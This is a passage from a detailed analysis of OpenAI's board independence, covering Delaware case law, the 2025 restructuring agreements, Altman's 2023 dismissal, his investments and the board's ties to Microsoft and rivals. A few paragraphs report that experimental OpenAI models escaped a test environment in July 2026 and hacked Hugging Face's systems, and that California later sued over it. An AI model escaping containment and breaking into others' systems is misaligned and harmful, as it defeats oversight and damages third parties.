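| Second Foundation-only director | 14 | 12 | To be determined (before Christiano's appointment) |
| Independent majority on the Group's board | 15 | 13 | Potentially noncompliant |
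| Three independent committees | 16 | 14 | Compliance uncertain |
| Annual public report on the mission | 17 | 15 | To be determined |
| Annual training for shared directors | 21 | 19 | Presumed compliant |

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the table.

The coalition concedes that OpenAI has an independent majority if independence only means not working for the company, because Altman is the only employee or manager on the board. But it objects that six of the ten then-directors of the Foundation had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It lists Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI, and a data-centre fund in which Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner. The other four run companies that use OpenAI's models: Taylor at Sierra, D'Angelo at Quora, Vélez at Nubank and Vince at BNY.

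All six are Group directors. If all these ties were disqualifying, only three of the nine Group directors would be independent, two short of a majority. If the ties disqualified Altman and any three of the others, the Group would still have exactly the five independent directors it needs. So the coalition must show that the ties disqualify at least four of the five outside directors on its list, and those ties vary widely in kind and size. A bank's purchase of AI services would not obviously influence its chief executive's judgment as much as a start-up's dependence on OpenAI's models would.

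Paragraph 15 also creates a legal obstacle because it makes the Group board's determination decisive. Showing that an outsider would have decided differently would not be enough. The attorney general would probably have to show that the board never made a determination, or made one in bad faith, since contract law generally requires a party with discretion to use it honestly. Nobody outside OpenAI can assess either possibility without the board's records, so "potentially noncompliant" is about the strongest conclusion the public evidence supports.

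The coalition's rating on the mission-only rule has weaker support. It relies mainly on an incident in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but it does not show that any director put stockholders' returns ahead of the mission. The rule governs what directors consider, and the coalition itself says employees made many of the relevant decisions. It also says it does not know whether the SSC had a part in the events leading up to the incident.

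The coalition found no public confirmation that the three committees exist or of who is on them. This would be the easiest of its complaints for OpenAI to resolve, since OpenAI would only need to publish the members' names.

### The annual mission report

Under paragraph 17, the Group must publish at least one report a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. The coalition found in September 2026 that no report had appeared. It expected the first one soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025, although the memorandum gives no exact date.

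OpenAI could use the report to finally name its independent directors and the standard it applies, but paragraph 17 doesn't require it to. The Group could arguably comply by describing its products and research without mentioning the board. The coalition asked OpenAI to include the independent directors' names, the standard and the membership of the three committees. It also asked for an account of how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between the two, including whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The request about lawyers is a good one, because if the same lawyers advise the charity and the company it supervises, the charity's directors may never hear the strongest case for overruling the company.

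### How Delaware courts judge independence

The Group board's determination may settle a dispute about the memorandum, but it would not bind a Delaware court hearing a claim of disloyalty. Delaware judges ask whether a particular director could decide a particular matter impartially, given who stands to gain or lose from it.

The question comes up most often in derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to pursue it. The shareholder can go ahead without asking the board only if at least half of the directors, or five on a board of nine, could not make that decision impartially. Under the test that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the court asks whether each director gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong,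 faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability.

The best-known decision on social ties is *In re Oracle* (2003). Shareholders of the software company Oracle accused its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares before bad news became public. Oracle appointed two newer directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. After a long investigation, they recommended against it. But one of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor, another was an alumnus who had given the university a lot of money, and Ellison had donated millions to it and discussed giving more.

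Neither professor depended on the accused for his salary or position, and the judge did not find that either had acted in bad faith, but he still refused to end the case on their recommendation. He reasoned that people care about their colleagues, institutions and standing as well as their income, and that it would have been hard for the two men to accuse a fellow professor and major donors of insider trading. A finding that a director is not independent does not establish that anyone did wrong, and the accused directors later won the case on its merits.

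Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence because it wanted to end a lawsuit. In an ordinary derivative suit, the shareholder has to raise doubt about the directors' independence, and judges are less receptive to evidence of friendship. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a case about Martha Stewart's media company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that being friends and moving in the same social circles was not enough to raise that doubt without facts suggesting an unusually close bond.

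*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gives an example of such facts. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued its directors and executives. Whether the suit could proceed without the board's approval depended on one director, W. J. Rankin, who had worked at Blue Bell for decades and become its chief financial officer. The chief executive's family had given him his start there and later led a fundraising effort that put his name on a building at a local college. The Delaware Supreme Court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue a member of that family.

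Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on whether the same person should be both chief executive and chair. The lower court took this as a sign of independence. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a director would find it much harder to sue someone he owes his career to than to oppose him on a governance question. By the same reasoning, one vote against Altman would not prove that an OpenAI director is independent on every question.

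The court in *Marchand* also let the shareholder pursue a claim that Blue Bell's directors had made no good-faith effort to set up board-level oversight of food safety, the most important risk for a company that makes only ice cream. A shareholder of the Group might try the same argument about the safety of its models. The SSC would be an obvious defence, since Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee.

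Under these decisions, courts consider ties that the exchanges' fixed thresholds miss. The hypothetical director from the previous section, who runs a private investment business with the Group's chief executive, passed every threshold. A Delaware judge would want to know how much she had invested in that business, how long the two had been partners and whether the decision at issue threatened him. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), co-owning a private plane with a controlling shareholder was enough to cast doubt on a director's independence, because it suggested a very close friendship.

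### The 2025 amendment and the challenge to it

In *Sandys*, the game developer Zynga had not classed two of its directors as independent under Nasdaq's standard, and the court also counted this as evidence that they were not independent. Delaware judges treated a company's findings under exchange rules as useful evidence, but a director who passed an exchange's test could still fail the court's own test.

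Passing the test has counted for much more since March 2025, when Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21. The bill amended section 144 of the state's corporation statute, which covers transactions where a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a conflict. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's independence standard, the court must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction he or she is not a party to. If the conflict involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the standard to the director's ties with that shareholder. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction, or a material relationship with somebody who does.

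The amendment also created safe harbours for these transactions. Most deals with a controlling shareholder qualify if either a properly informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve them. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that a court can then neither undo the deal nor award damages for it. According to Cooley, many observers saw the bill as an effort to keep companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware because of recent court decisions.

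A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged the amendment as unconstitutional. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, referred two questions to the state's Supreme Court. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, these were whether the safe harbours unlawfully took away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, and whether the legislature could cut off claims that had already arisen. On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Supreme Court upheld the amendment on both points. The decision was unanimous, as Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) notes.

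OpenAI's directors do not have the new presumption today, because the Group is not a listed company. The Foundation's directors can never have it for their work at the charity, which has no stock to list. If the Group lists, its board's finding that a director is independent under the exchange's rules will become more useful to that director and harder for others to challenge. That is a good reason to examine the finding closely when the Group first publishes it.

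The safe harbours would be awkward for OpenAI to use in any deal between the Group and the Foundation. The Foundation is a controlling shareholder under the amended statute, because it can choose a majority of the Group's directors. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have such deals approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors, by disinterested minority shareholders, or by both. But all nine Group directors are also directors of the Foundation and so owe duties to the other side of the deal. A court might well find that none of them is disinterested. The Group could appoint new directors, ask its other shareholders to vote on the deal, or be ready to prove that the deal was fair.

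Section 144 also has very little bearing on a model release. It covers transactions in which an insider has a conflict, and its definition of a material interest excludes benefits that go to the company or its stockholders generally. If an early release raised the value of every Group share by 10%, the director with $200 million of stock would gain $20 million. But every other stockholder would gain the same 10%, so the statute would not treat this as a conflict. Similarly, under Delaware's PBC law, owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict when directors balance profit against the public purpose.

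Her position might be different at the Foundation. If she voted on the same release as a member of the SSC, she would be acting for a charity that has no stockholders and whose beneficiaries would not share her $20 million. She could argue that her interests matched the Foundation's because it would also gain through its shares. But the charity exists to benefit humanity, and a court could reasonably conclude that her personal gain was a conflict at the Foundation even if it was not one at the Group.

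### Who could bring a case

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the obvious plaintiffs in a suit over a breach of duty at the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could act if the Foundation's directors appointed or failed to remove Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC let a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons. They would not have to meet the requirements for a derivative suit, because they represent the public rather than a shareholder.

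Shareholders of the Group can sue over harm to the Group, but they have no standing to sue on the charity's behalf. Delaware's PBC law lets them challenge how the directors balanced profit against the public purpose only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares, worth about $15 billion at the $730 billion valuation of February 2026. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million would be enough. A suit over the mission-only rule might avoid this ownership requirement, because that rule replaces the balancing duty on safety matters. But most investors have little reason to bring such a suit, since it would claim that the directors gave investors' interests too much weight.

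The Foundation is the shareholder with the best reason to sue, but nine of the eleven people who would decide whether to sue are Group directors.

Everyone else has to persuade an attorney general to act. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He could not rewrite the agreement alone, since both sides must consent in writing before it can end. But his decision not to object depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI left out a director's material interest during the review, he might have grounds to reopen the matter.

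The attorney general and the Foundation, the parties to the memorandum, agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear any dispute about it. In November 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group in that court over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to what the mission-only rule forbids its directors to do. But the claims named on the complaint's first page are for unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta can win those claims without proving what any director was thinking about, which he would probably have to prove under the mission-only rule.

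An attorney general who only wants to know how the Group's board applied paragraph 15 can ask without suing. Paragraph 18 of the memorandum requires senior people from the Group to be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee to be available twice a year. He could ask them for the board's written determination on each director. Bonta might not get it easily, since his complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and answering subpoenas with little more than public information. OpenAI had not yet responded to a request for comment when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported the suit on the day Bonta announced it.

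## Checking independence from management

Altman is the only employee or manager on either of OpenAI's boards, so all the other directors pass the simplest test of independence from management. But a director who has never worked for a company can still be unable to stand up to its chief executive. He may have picked her for the board, or the two may share investments. She may know only what he chooses to tell her. Even if the board votes to dismiss him, the decision may be reversed.

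The best evidence on these points comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him four days later. Much of the detail emerged in April and May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor. The witnesses testified under oath, but nearly all had a past decision or a business interest to defend.

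### Why four directors dismissed Altman

The charity's board had six members at the time. Altman, Brockman (who chaired it) and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that day, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. OpenAI also described the three outsiders as independent and said the independent directors held no equity in the company.

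If the decision took a majority of all six directors, the three outsiders could not have made it without the vote of someone who worked under Altman. A board with an independent majority would not have had that problem, which is a good argument for the requirement in the 2025 agreements.

In video testimony, Toner cited Altman's lack of "honesty and candor" and his "resistance to board oversight" as grounds for dismissing him, according to Local News Matters (2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reported. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he put it into a 52-page document.

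Altman disputes this. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He agreed that trust had broken down and described a big difference of opinion with the directors.

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the old board's public statement had given its reasons accurately and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, by then the chair, told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith, KION reported.

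The committee was part of the new board, which was working with Altman. It had little to gain from a finding that the previous directors were honest and within their rights, so that part of the review is fairly persuasive. The conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal is weaker than it sounds, because a board with broad discretion is almost never obliged to dismiss anyone. The lawyers could reach it without deciding that the previous directors were wrong about him.

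The review also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. The finding and her testimony could both be right, since directors can stop trusting a chief executive's reports about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The loss of trust is arguably the more serious problem, because a board that cannot rely on those reports will struggle to judge safety.

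### How the dismissal came undone

Over the weekend, employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave. Investors also put heavy pressure on the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The remaining directors met OpenAI's rival Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. By Tuesday 21 November they had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

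The two executives who had supplied the board's evidence also changed sides. Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, publicly supported Altman's return. The Verge (2026) reported that, by some accounts, she had more or less started the internal discussion about him and had given Sutskever much of his material.

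One explanation for the reversal is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever criticized his fellow directors for rushing, for their inexperience and for taking poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he could never get clear reasons from the board.

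The other explanation is that the staff and investors had too much to lose for any amount of preparation to have helped. Nobody can rule this out, but the directors never gave the staff a detailed case to consider. The events of November 2023 are therefore better evidence that an unprepared board could not make a dismissal last than that no board could.

The old board also had a reason for secrecy. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, and an inquiry with proper notice would have given them time to win over a third director. Eight of the nine members of the Group's present board do not work for Altman, so a committee of outsiders could investigate him without that risk. If a simple majority is enough, five of those eight could dismiss him.

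The present board is therefore stronger on paper. But D'Angelo is its only member who has voted to dismiss Altman, and all the directors know that the three who voted with him lost their seats. Someone checking the board's independence should ask how it would manage a dismissal today. A serious plan would include a successor who has agreed to stay even if senior staff object, a law firm that does not also advise management, and a written case that the directors could show to employees and investors on the first day. The directors should also know which contracts or financing would be at risk if Altman left. The board could reasonably keep the plan confidential, but it should be able to tell an attorney general that it has one.

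At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the Foundation and the Group, and asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman replied that he had "no present intent of doing so", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The question was slightly unfair, since Altman has only one vote on either board. The double role matters more for the Foundation's staff. If the Foundation's directors wanted help preparing a case against the Group's chief executive, they would naturally ask these staff, who also work for him.

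### Who chose the new directors

On 21 November 2023, while negotiating his return, Altman proposed a three-member board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, in a text conversation with Microsoft executives. The technology news site GeekWire described the conversation after the court released an unredacted copy. OpenAI ended up with that board. These are presumably the three voting members on the charity's 2023 tax return, which counted all of them as independent under a test that does not consider who proposed a director.

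Altman testified that he would return only if a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me" replaced the old one. Molo also showed the court texts in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed candidates for the new board, including Taylor. Altman answered that he had needed reassurance before returning, and that the board that fired him had made the new appointments and rehired him, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

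Other facts support Altman's account. His list included D'Angelo, who had just voted to dismiss him. He accepted Summers with obvious reluctance, and he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. A demand for directors who "would work with me" could simply mean he wanted people who would talk to him before acting.

Chief executives often suggest directors, and that alone is a poor reason to call someone biased. But the bargaining here was unusual. Altman could refuse to return, and many staff were threatening to leave if he didn't come back, so the outgoing directors had little room to insist on people he disliked. This doesn't show that Taylor has favoured Altman since. Unlike the director in *Marchand*, who owed his whole career to the chief executive's family, Taylor has his own company, although it uses OpenAI's models. Still, the bargaining is a reason to examine Taylor's conduct as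 chair more closely than the standard tests would require.

Taylor and D'Angelo are the only current directors from that list. For the other six outsiders on the Group's board, a nominating committee should record who first suggested each of them, whether Altman interviewed them, and whether he could have blocked the appointment. For example, Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann in the same text conversation.

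A chief executive can also influence which directors stay. Altman invited Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, to join the board in 2020. After she disclosed in 2022 that Musk was the father of her twins, some directors wanted her to leave. Brockman testified that he and Altman persuaded them to let her stay. Zilis considered Altman a friend, but she testified that several incidents while she was on the board had made her worry about his candour. A director whom the chief executive chose and likes may still not trust everything he does.

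### Who controls what the board knows

"I was used to the board not being informed about things," Toner testified. She learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). According to a Business Insider extract in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The two reports differ on how she found out, but management did not tell her in either account.

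Another of her examples was GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. It had not gone through the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release, and Altman told the directors that it didn't need to. Musk's lawyers said his statement was false. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they paid to testify about charity governance, said that if they were right, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His point is sound for any board, because directors who excuse a false report when nothing went wrong will have no way of knowing when the next one matters.

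In 2023 the directors got most of their evidence about Altman from Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever was also a director, so he could raise his concerns with the others as a colleague. On the Group's present board, Altman is the only executive. Replacing executives with outsiders makes a board less beholden to the chief executive but more dependent on him for information, unless the directors have other ways to get it.

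In March 2024, OpenAI announced a hotline through which employees and contractors can report concerns anonymously. How much this helps the board depends on who reads the reports. If reports go first to managers who work for Sam Altman, the chief executive, a complaint about him may never reach an independent director.

Taylor's testimony is the best evidence that things have improved. He told the court that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members" and had exceeded his expectations in building the company. Taylor has chaired the board since Altman's return and has seen far more of its business than any outsider. He was not a director before then, so his experience does not contradict Toner's or McCauley's. His testimony also has an unavoidable limit, because a director who didn't know the chief executive was hiding something would probably call him forthright too.

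A regulator can check the board's independence from management by comparing what Altman told the directors with what they learned from other people. For each major release or safety incident, the board's papers should show when management knew about it, when the directors did, and who told them. A regulator could check ten such events in an afternoon. If the directors repeatedly heard first from someone other than management, as Toner says she did with ChatGPT, they may be unable to supervise management even if they meet every formal test of independence. The comparison is especially important for new models because, as Stokel-Walker notes, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the SSC intervenes.

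### Altman's outside investments

Altman owns no OpenAI stock directly, although Molo pointed out that he had held an indirect interest through another company. Most of his fortune is in other businesses, and some of them deal with OpenAI. If OpenAI pays one of them too much, or makes it more valuable just by signing a contract, he can gain while OpenAI loses. The executives who would normally catch a bad deal work for him, so the independent directors have to do it.

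Molo showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion on 31 December 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs. Altman also had $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras. He had sold his stake in one of the nine, Reddit, by the end of 2025.

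The size of a company's contract with OpenAI is a poor guide to the size of Altman's conflict of interest. Cerebras has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but if that deal doubled Cerebras's value, Altman would gain only $3.2 million. Helion has never sold OpenAI any power and has no revenue, so its value depends on what investors think it might achieve. A commitment from a customer as large as OpenAI could change their view a great deal.

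Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and chaired its board until March 2026. He testified that he asked OpenAI's directors to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and vouched for it as a good deal. Zilis, then a director, recalled a proposal to buy a large amount of energy from a company that had not shown its technology could work at scale. Altman and Brockman disclosed their investments in Helion and did not vote, but Zilis still thought the idea came "out of left field".

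In 2024 OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement that gives OpenAI the opportunity to buy Helion's power in future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides". When Molo asked what that had meant in practice, Altman said the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Helion also says he recused himself.

This recusal is narrow. By the time a deal comes up for final approval, someone has already suggested the supplier, argued for it and negotiated the price, and the directors see only the result. Altman's part in the early stages is understandable, since he says he spends "a huge percentage" of his time finding energy and computing power for OpenAI, but that work is also why his colleagues would take his recommendation seriously. Independent directors should ask for a record of what he did at each stage, and for a comparison with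 other suppliers by someone who does not report to him.

The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. At Helion's previous valuation of $5.4 billion, Altman's stake was about 30% of the company. At $35 billion, ignoring dilution, it would have been worth more than $10 billion, a paper gain of about $9 billion, or 18 times OpenAI's proposed investment. According to the same reporting, some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the investment because they worried their comments might end up in court. Directors who relied on the staff's written comments might have concluded that nobody objected.

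Reddit is a harder case. Altman's stake was worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024, and OpenAI signed a content deal with the company that May. Molo put the deal at $200 million and said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of a lawsuit, that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that other people were in the room. Taylor confirmed that Altman had not approved the deal and said he had helped to "bring down the temperature". If the directors knowingly chose to involve Altman, they were using their judgment about a conflict, which is what independent directors are for. The minutes should show whether they considered sending someone else.

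Altman used to hold the general partner position in the OpenAI Startup Fund, which backs young AI companies. A general partner normally decides what a fund buys. Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund, and that he held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026). If that is right, he had little to gain from it directly. But a general partner can direct a fund's money to companies in which he or his friends have already invested, and a form that covers only executives' income and shares would miss this.

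The list should also cover companies that do not yet deal with OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about working with OpenAI on data centres in space, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that GeekWire cites. He invests in Stoke through his family office. The directors need a list of all his investments, updated often enough that they can spot a conflict before negotiations begin.

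### Brockman's ties to Altman

Brockman told the court that he owns a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Musk's lawyers argued that money had given Brockman a reason to support Altman. They produced a 2017 email in which the head of Musk's family office told Musk that Altman had given Brockman a $10 million deal and that Brockman would "naturally" have more allegiance to Altman as a result. Brockman denied concealing the arrangement from Musk, but accepted that Musk had not known about it.

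Brockman is an employee and no longer a director, so nobody counts him as independent, but his ties to Altman still affect the board. Directors with doubts about a chief executive often ask the company's second most senior person for a private opinion. At OpenAI that person is Brockman, and the directors should know that he has part of his money in Altman's investments. In 2023 Brockman chaired the board, so he led the group that was supposed to supervise Altman.

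The same kind of tie could exist between Altman and an outside director, and none of the fixed thresholds would catch it. The simplest check is to look for overlaps between each director's private investments and Altman's, including funds and family trusts. Two people who each own a few shares in Stripe have no meaningful connection, but if a director's venture fund depends on Altman for its best investments, the board should not call her independent of management without explaining why.

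### The official inquiries and the verdict

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, during the trial, that it was investigating whether people use charities' money to inflate the value of companies in which insiders have invested. It cited press reports that OpenAI's new board had assigned an audit committee to review conflicts involving Altman and other insiders, but that the company had not disclosed any details. The House committee asked for a briefing on the audit committee by 22 May, along with all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. Those policies would be the right documents for anyone to start with. The House committee also repeated a report that the directors of 2023 knew little about Altman's investments, but Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts.

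Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before it lists its shares. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the stock once index funds included it, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They wanted Altman's conflicts and any dealings between OpenAI and its executives made public. The SEC declined to comment. Both letters are requests for information that draw heavily on news reports, so neither is evidence that Altman did anything wrong.

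Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter either. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the case failed on timing, the court never ruled on whether Altman misled the old board, whether his recusals were adequate, or whether the present directors are independent of him. The verdict therefore neither clears Altman on these points nor proves the testimony against him.

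The attorneys general of Delaware and California are better placed to find out. Neither signed the letter to the SEC, but both oversee the Foundation as a charity and could ask its directors when they first saw a full list of Altman's investments and what they did about it.

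## Checking independence from investors, cloud partners, suppliers and customers

A director can be independent of Altman and still have a stake in a company that OpenAI buys from, sells to or competes with. Five of the eight outsiders on the Group's board have reported ties of this kind, ranging from running a bank that uses OpenAI's models to owning shares in a chip maker that has a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion. The stock exchanges' fixed thresholds are poor at separating serious ties from trivial ones.

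### Why OpenAI's partners have so much influence

OpenAI can't replace a supplier as easily as most companies can, because only a few firms can provide the computing capacity it needs. It has also paid for some of that capacity with shares, so the same firm can be both its supplier and its investor. Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has been both, and has also resold OpenAI's models and competed for its customers.

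*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls a supplier that also holds a lot of shares a "superstakeholder". A supplier that only receives cash tends to prefer caution, because it wants a stable customer that will still be paying next year. A superstakeholder gains much more when a risky strategy succeeds. It also has more power than an ordinary shareholder, because it can withhold something the company cannot work without. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

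The chapter's main criticism is that AI companies have protected their boards against the wrong people. Class N stock, for example, prevents investors from electing the Group's directors, but it doesn't protect those directors from a supplier that threatens to slow deliveries. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it still helped reverse the board's most important decision.

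The chapter calls its account of those events speculative, and it describes a company with one dominant cloud partner. OpenAI has since made large deals with Amazon, Nvidia and others. These deals weaken Microsoft's hold on OpenAI, but they also give anyone checking a director's ties many more companies to ask about.

### Microsoft's seat without a vote

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023, and observers believe a substantial part of the investment was credits for Microsoft's cloud service. After Altman returned that November, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board.

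A board observer has no vote, but a supplier may value access to the board's papers more than a vote. If OpenAI's directors were considering moving a tenth of its computing to Amazon, Microsoft's observer could learn what Amazon charges and how badly OpenAI wants to switch. Microsoft could then adjust its offer. The directors might also speak less freely about Microsoft with its representative in the room.

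Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that an observer was unnecessary. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were also examining the partnership, which probably made the seat not worth keeping. Apple, which was about to add ChatGPT to its devices, did not take up a similar seat that the press had expected it to get. Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*, welcomed the outcome. Later that month, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report, which suggests he was right.

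Besides its stake of roughly 27% at closing, Microsoft has important contracts with OpenAI. An agreement announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies have renegotiated several times since 2019, so a nominating committee should read the current contract rather than rely on these figures.

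EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that asked Bonta to revisit his agreement, argued in May 2026 that Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives Nadella and Kevin Scott raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board (published by the Economic Security Project). "Hand-picked" seems too strong. The messages show the executives discussing and suggesting candidates, but they do not show that Microsoft could veto anyone. A director suggested by an investor also isn't dependent on that investor unless she has something to gain from pleasing that investor.

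### Ties to rivals

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The government does not have to prove that the companies coordinated their prices or plans, because rivals with a shared director could easily do so. The usual remedy is for the director to resign from one of the companies.

The ban applies only if each corporation has capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold, now a little over $50 million. Two companies may also share a director if the sales on which they compete are below about $5 million at either company, below 2% of total sales at either, or below 4% of total sales at both.

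Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not observers. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department argued in a filing in Musk's lawsuit that a company should not be able to avoid the ban by sending an observer instead. This makes sense if the worry is about access to information, because an observer receives the same papers as a director.

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI start-ups he was involved in, according to Fortune (2024). One of them was Inflection AI, a chatbot developer he had co-founded the year before. He was also a director of Microsoft, which was becoming OpenAI's competitor as well as its partner.

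Shivon Zilis's tie to Musk was harder to see. She had twins while she was a director and did not at first tell the board that Musk was their father. After Musk left OpenAI in 2018, she sometimes gave him information about it, even before she joined the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) describes her as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders.

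OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Shivon Zilis as an ally of Musk who helped with his plans to poach OpenAI employees for his own AI company. California Insider (2026) reported that when they asked whether her job included funneling information to him while she was on the board, she said "Certainly not". Both sides were trying to win a lawsuit, so neither account is neutral. But even if she was entirely loyal to OpenAI, the other directors needed to know about her relationship with Musk, because they were discussing confidential plans in front of her.

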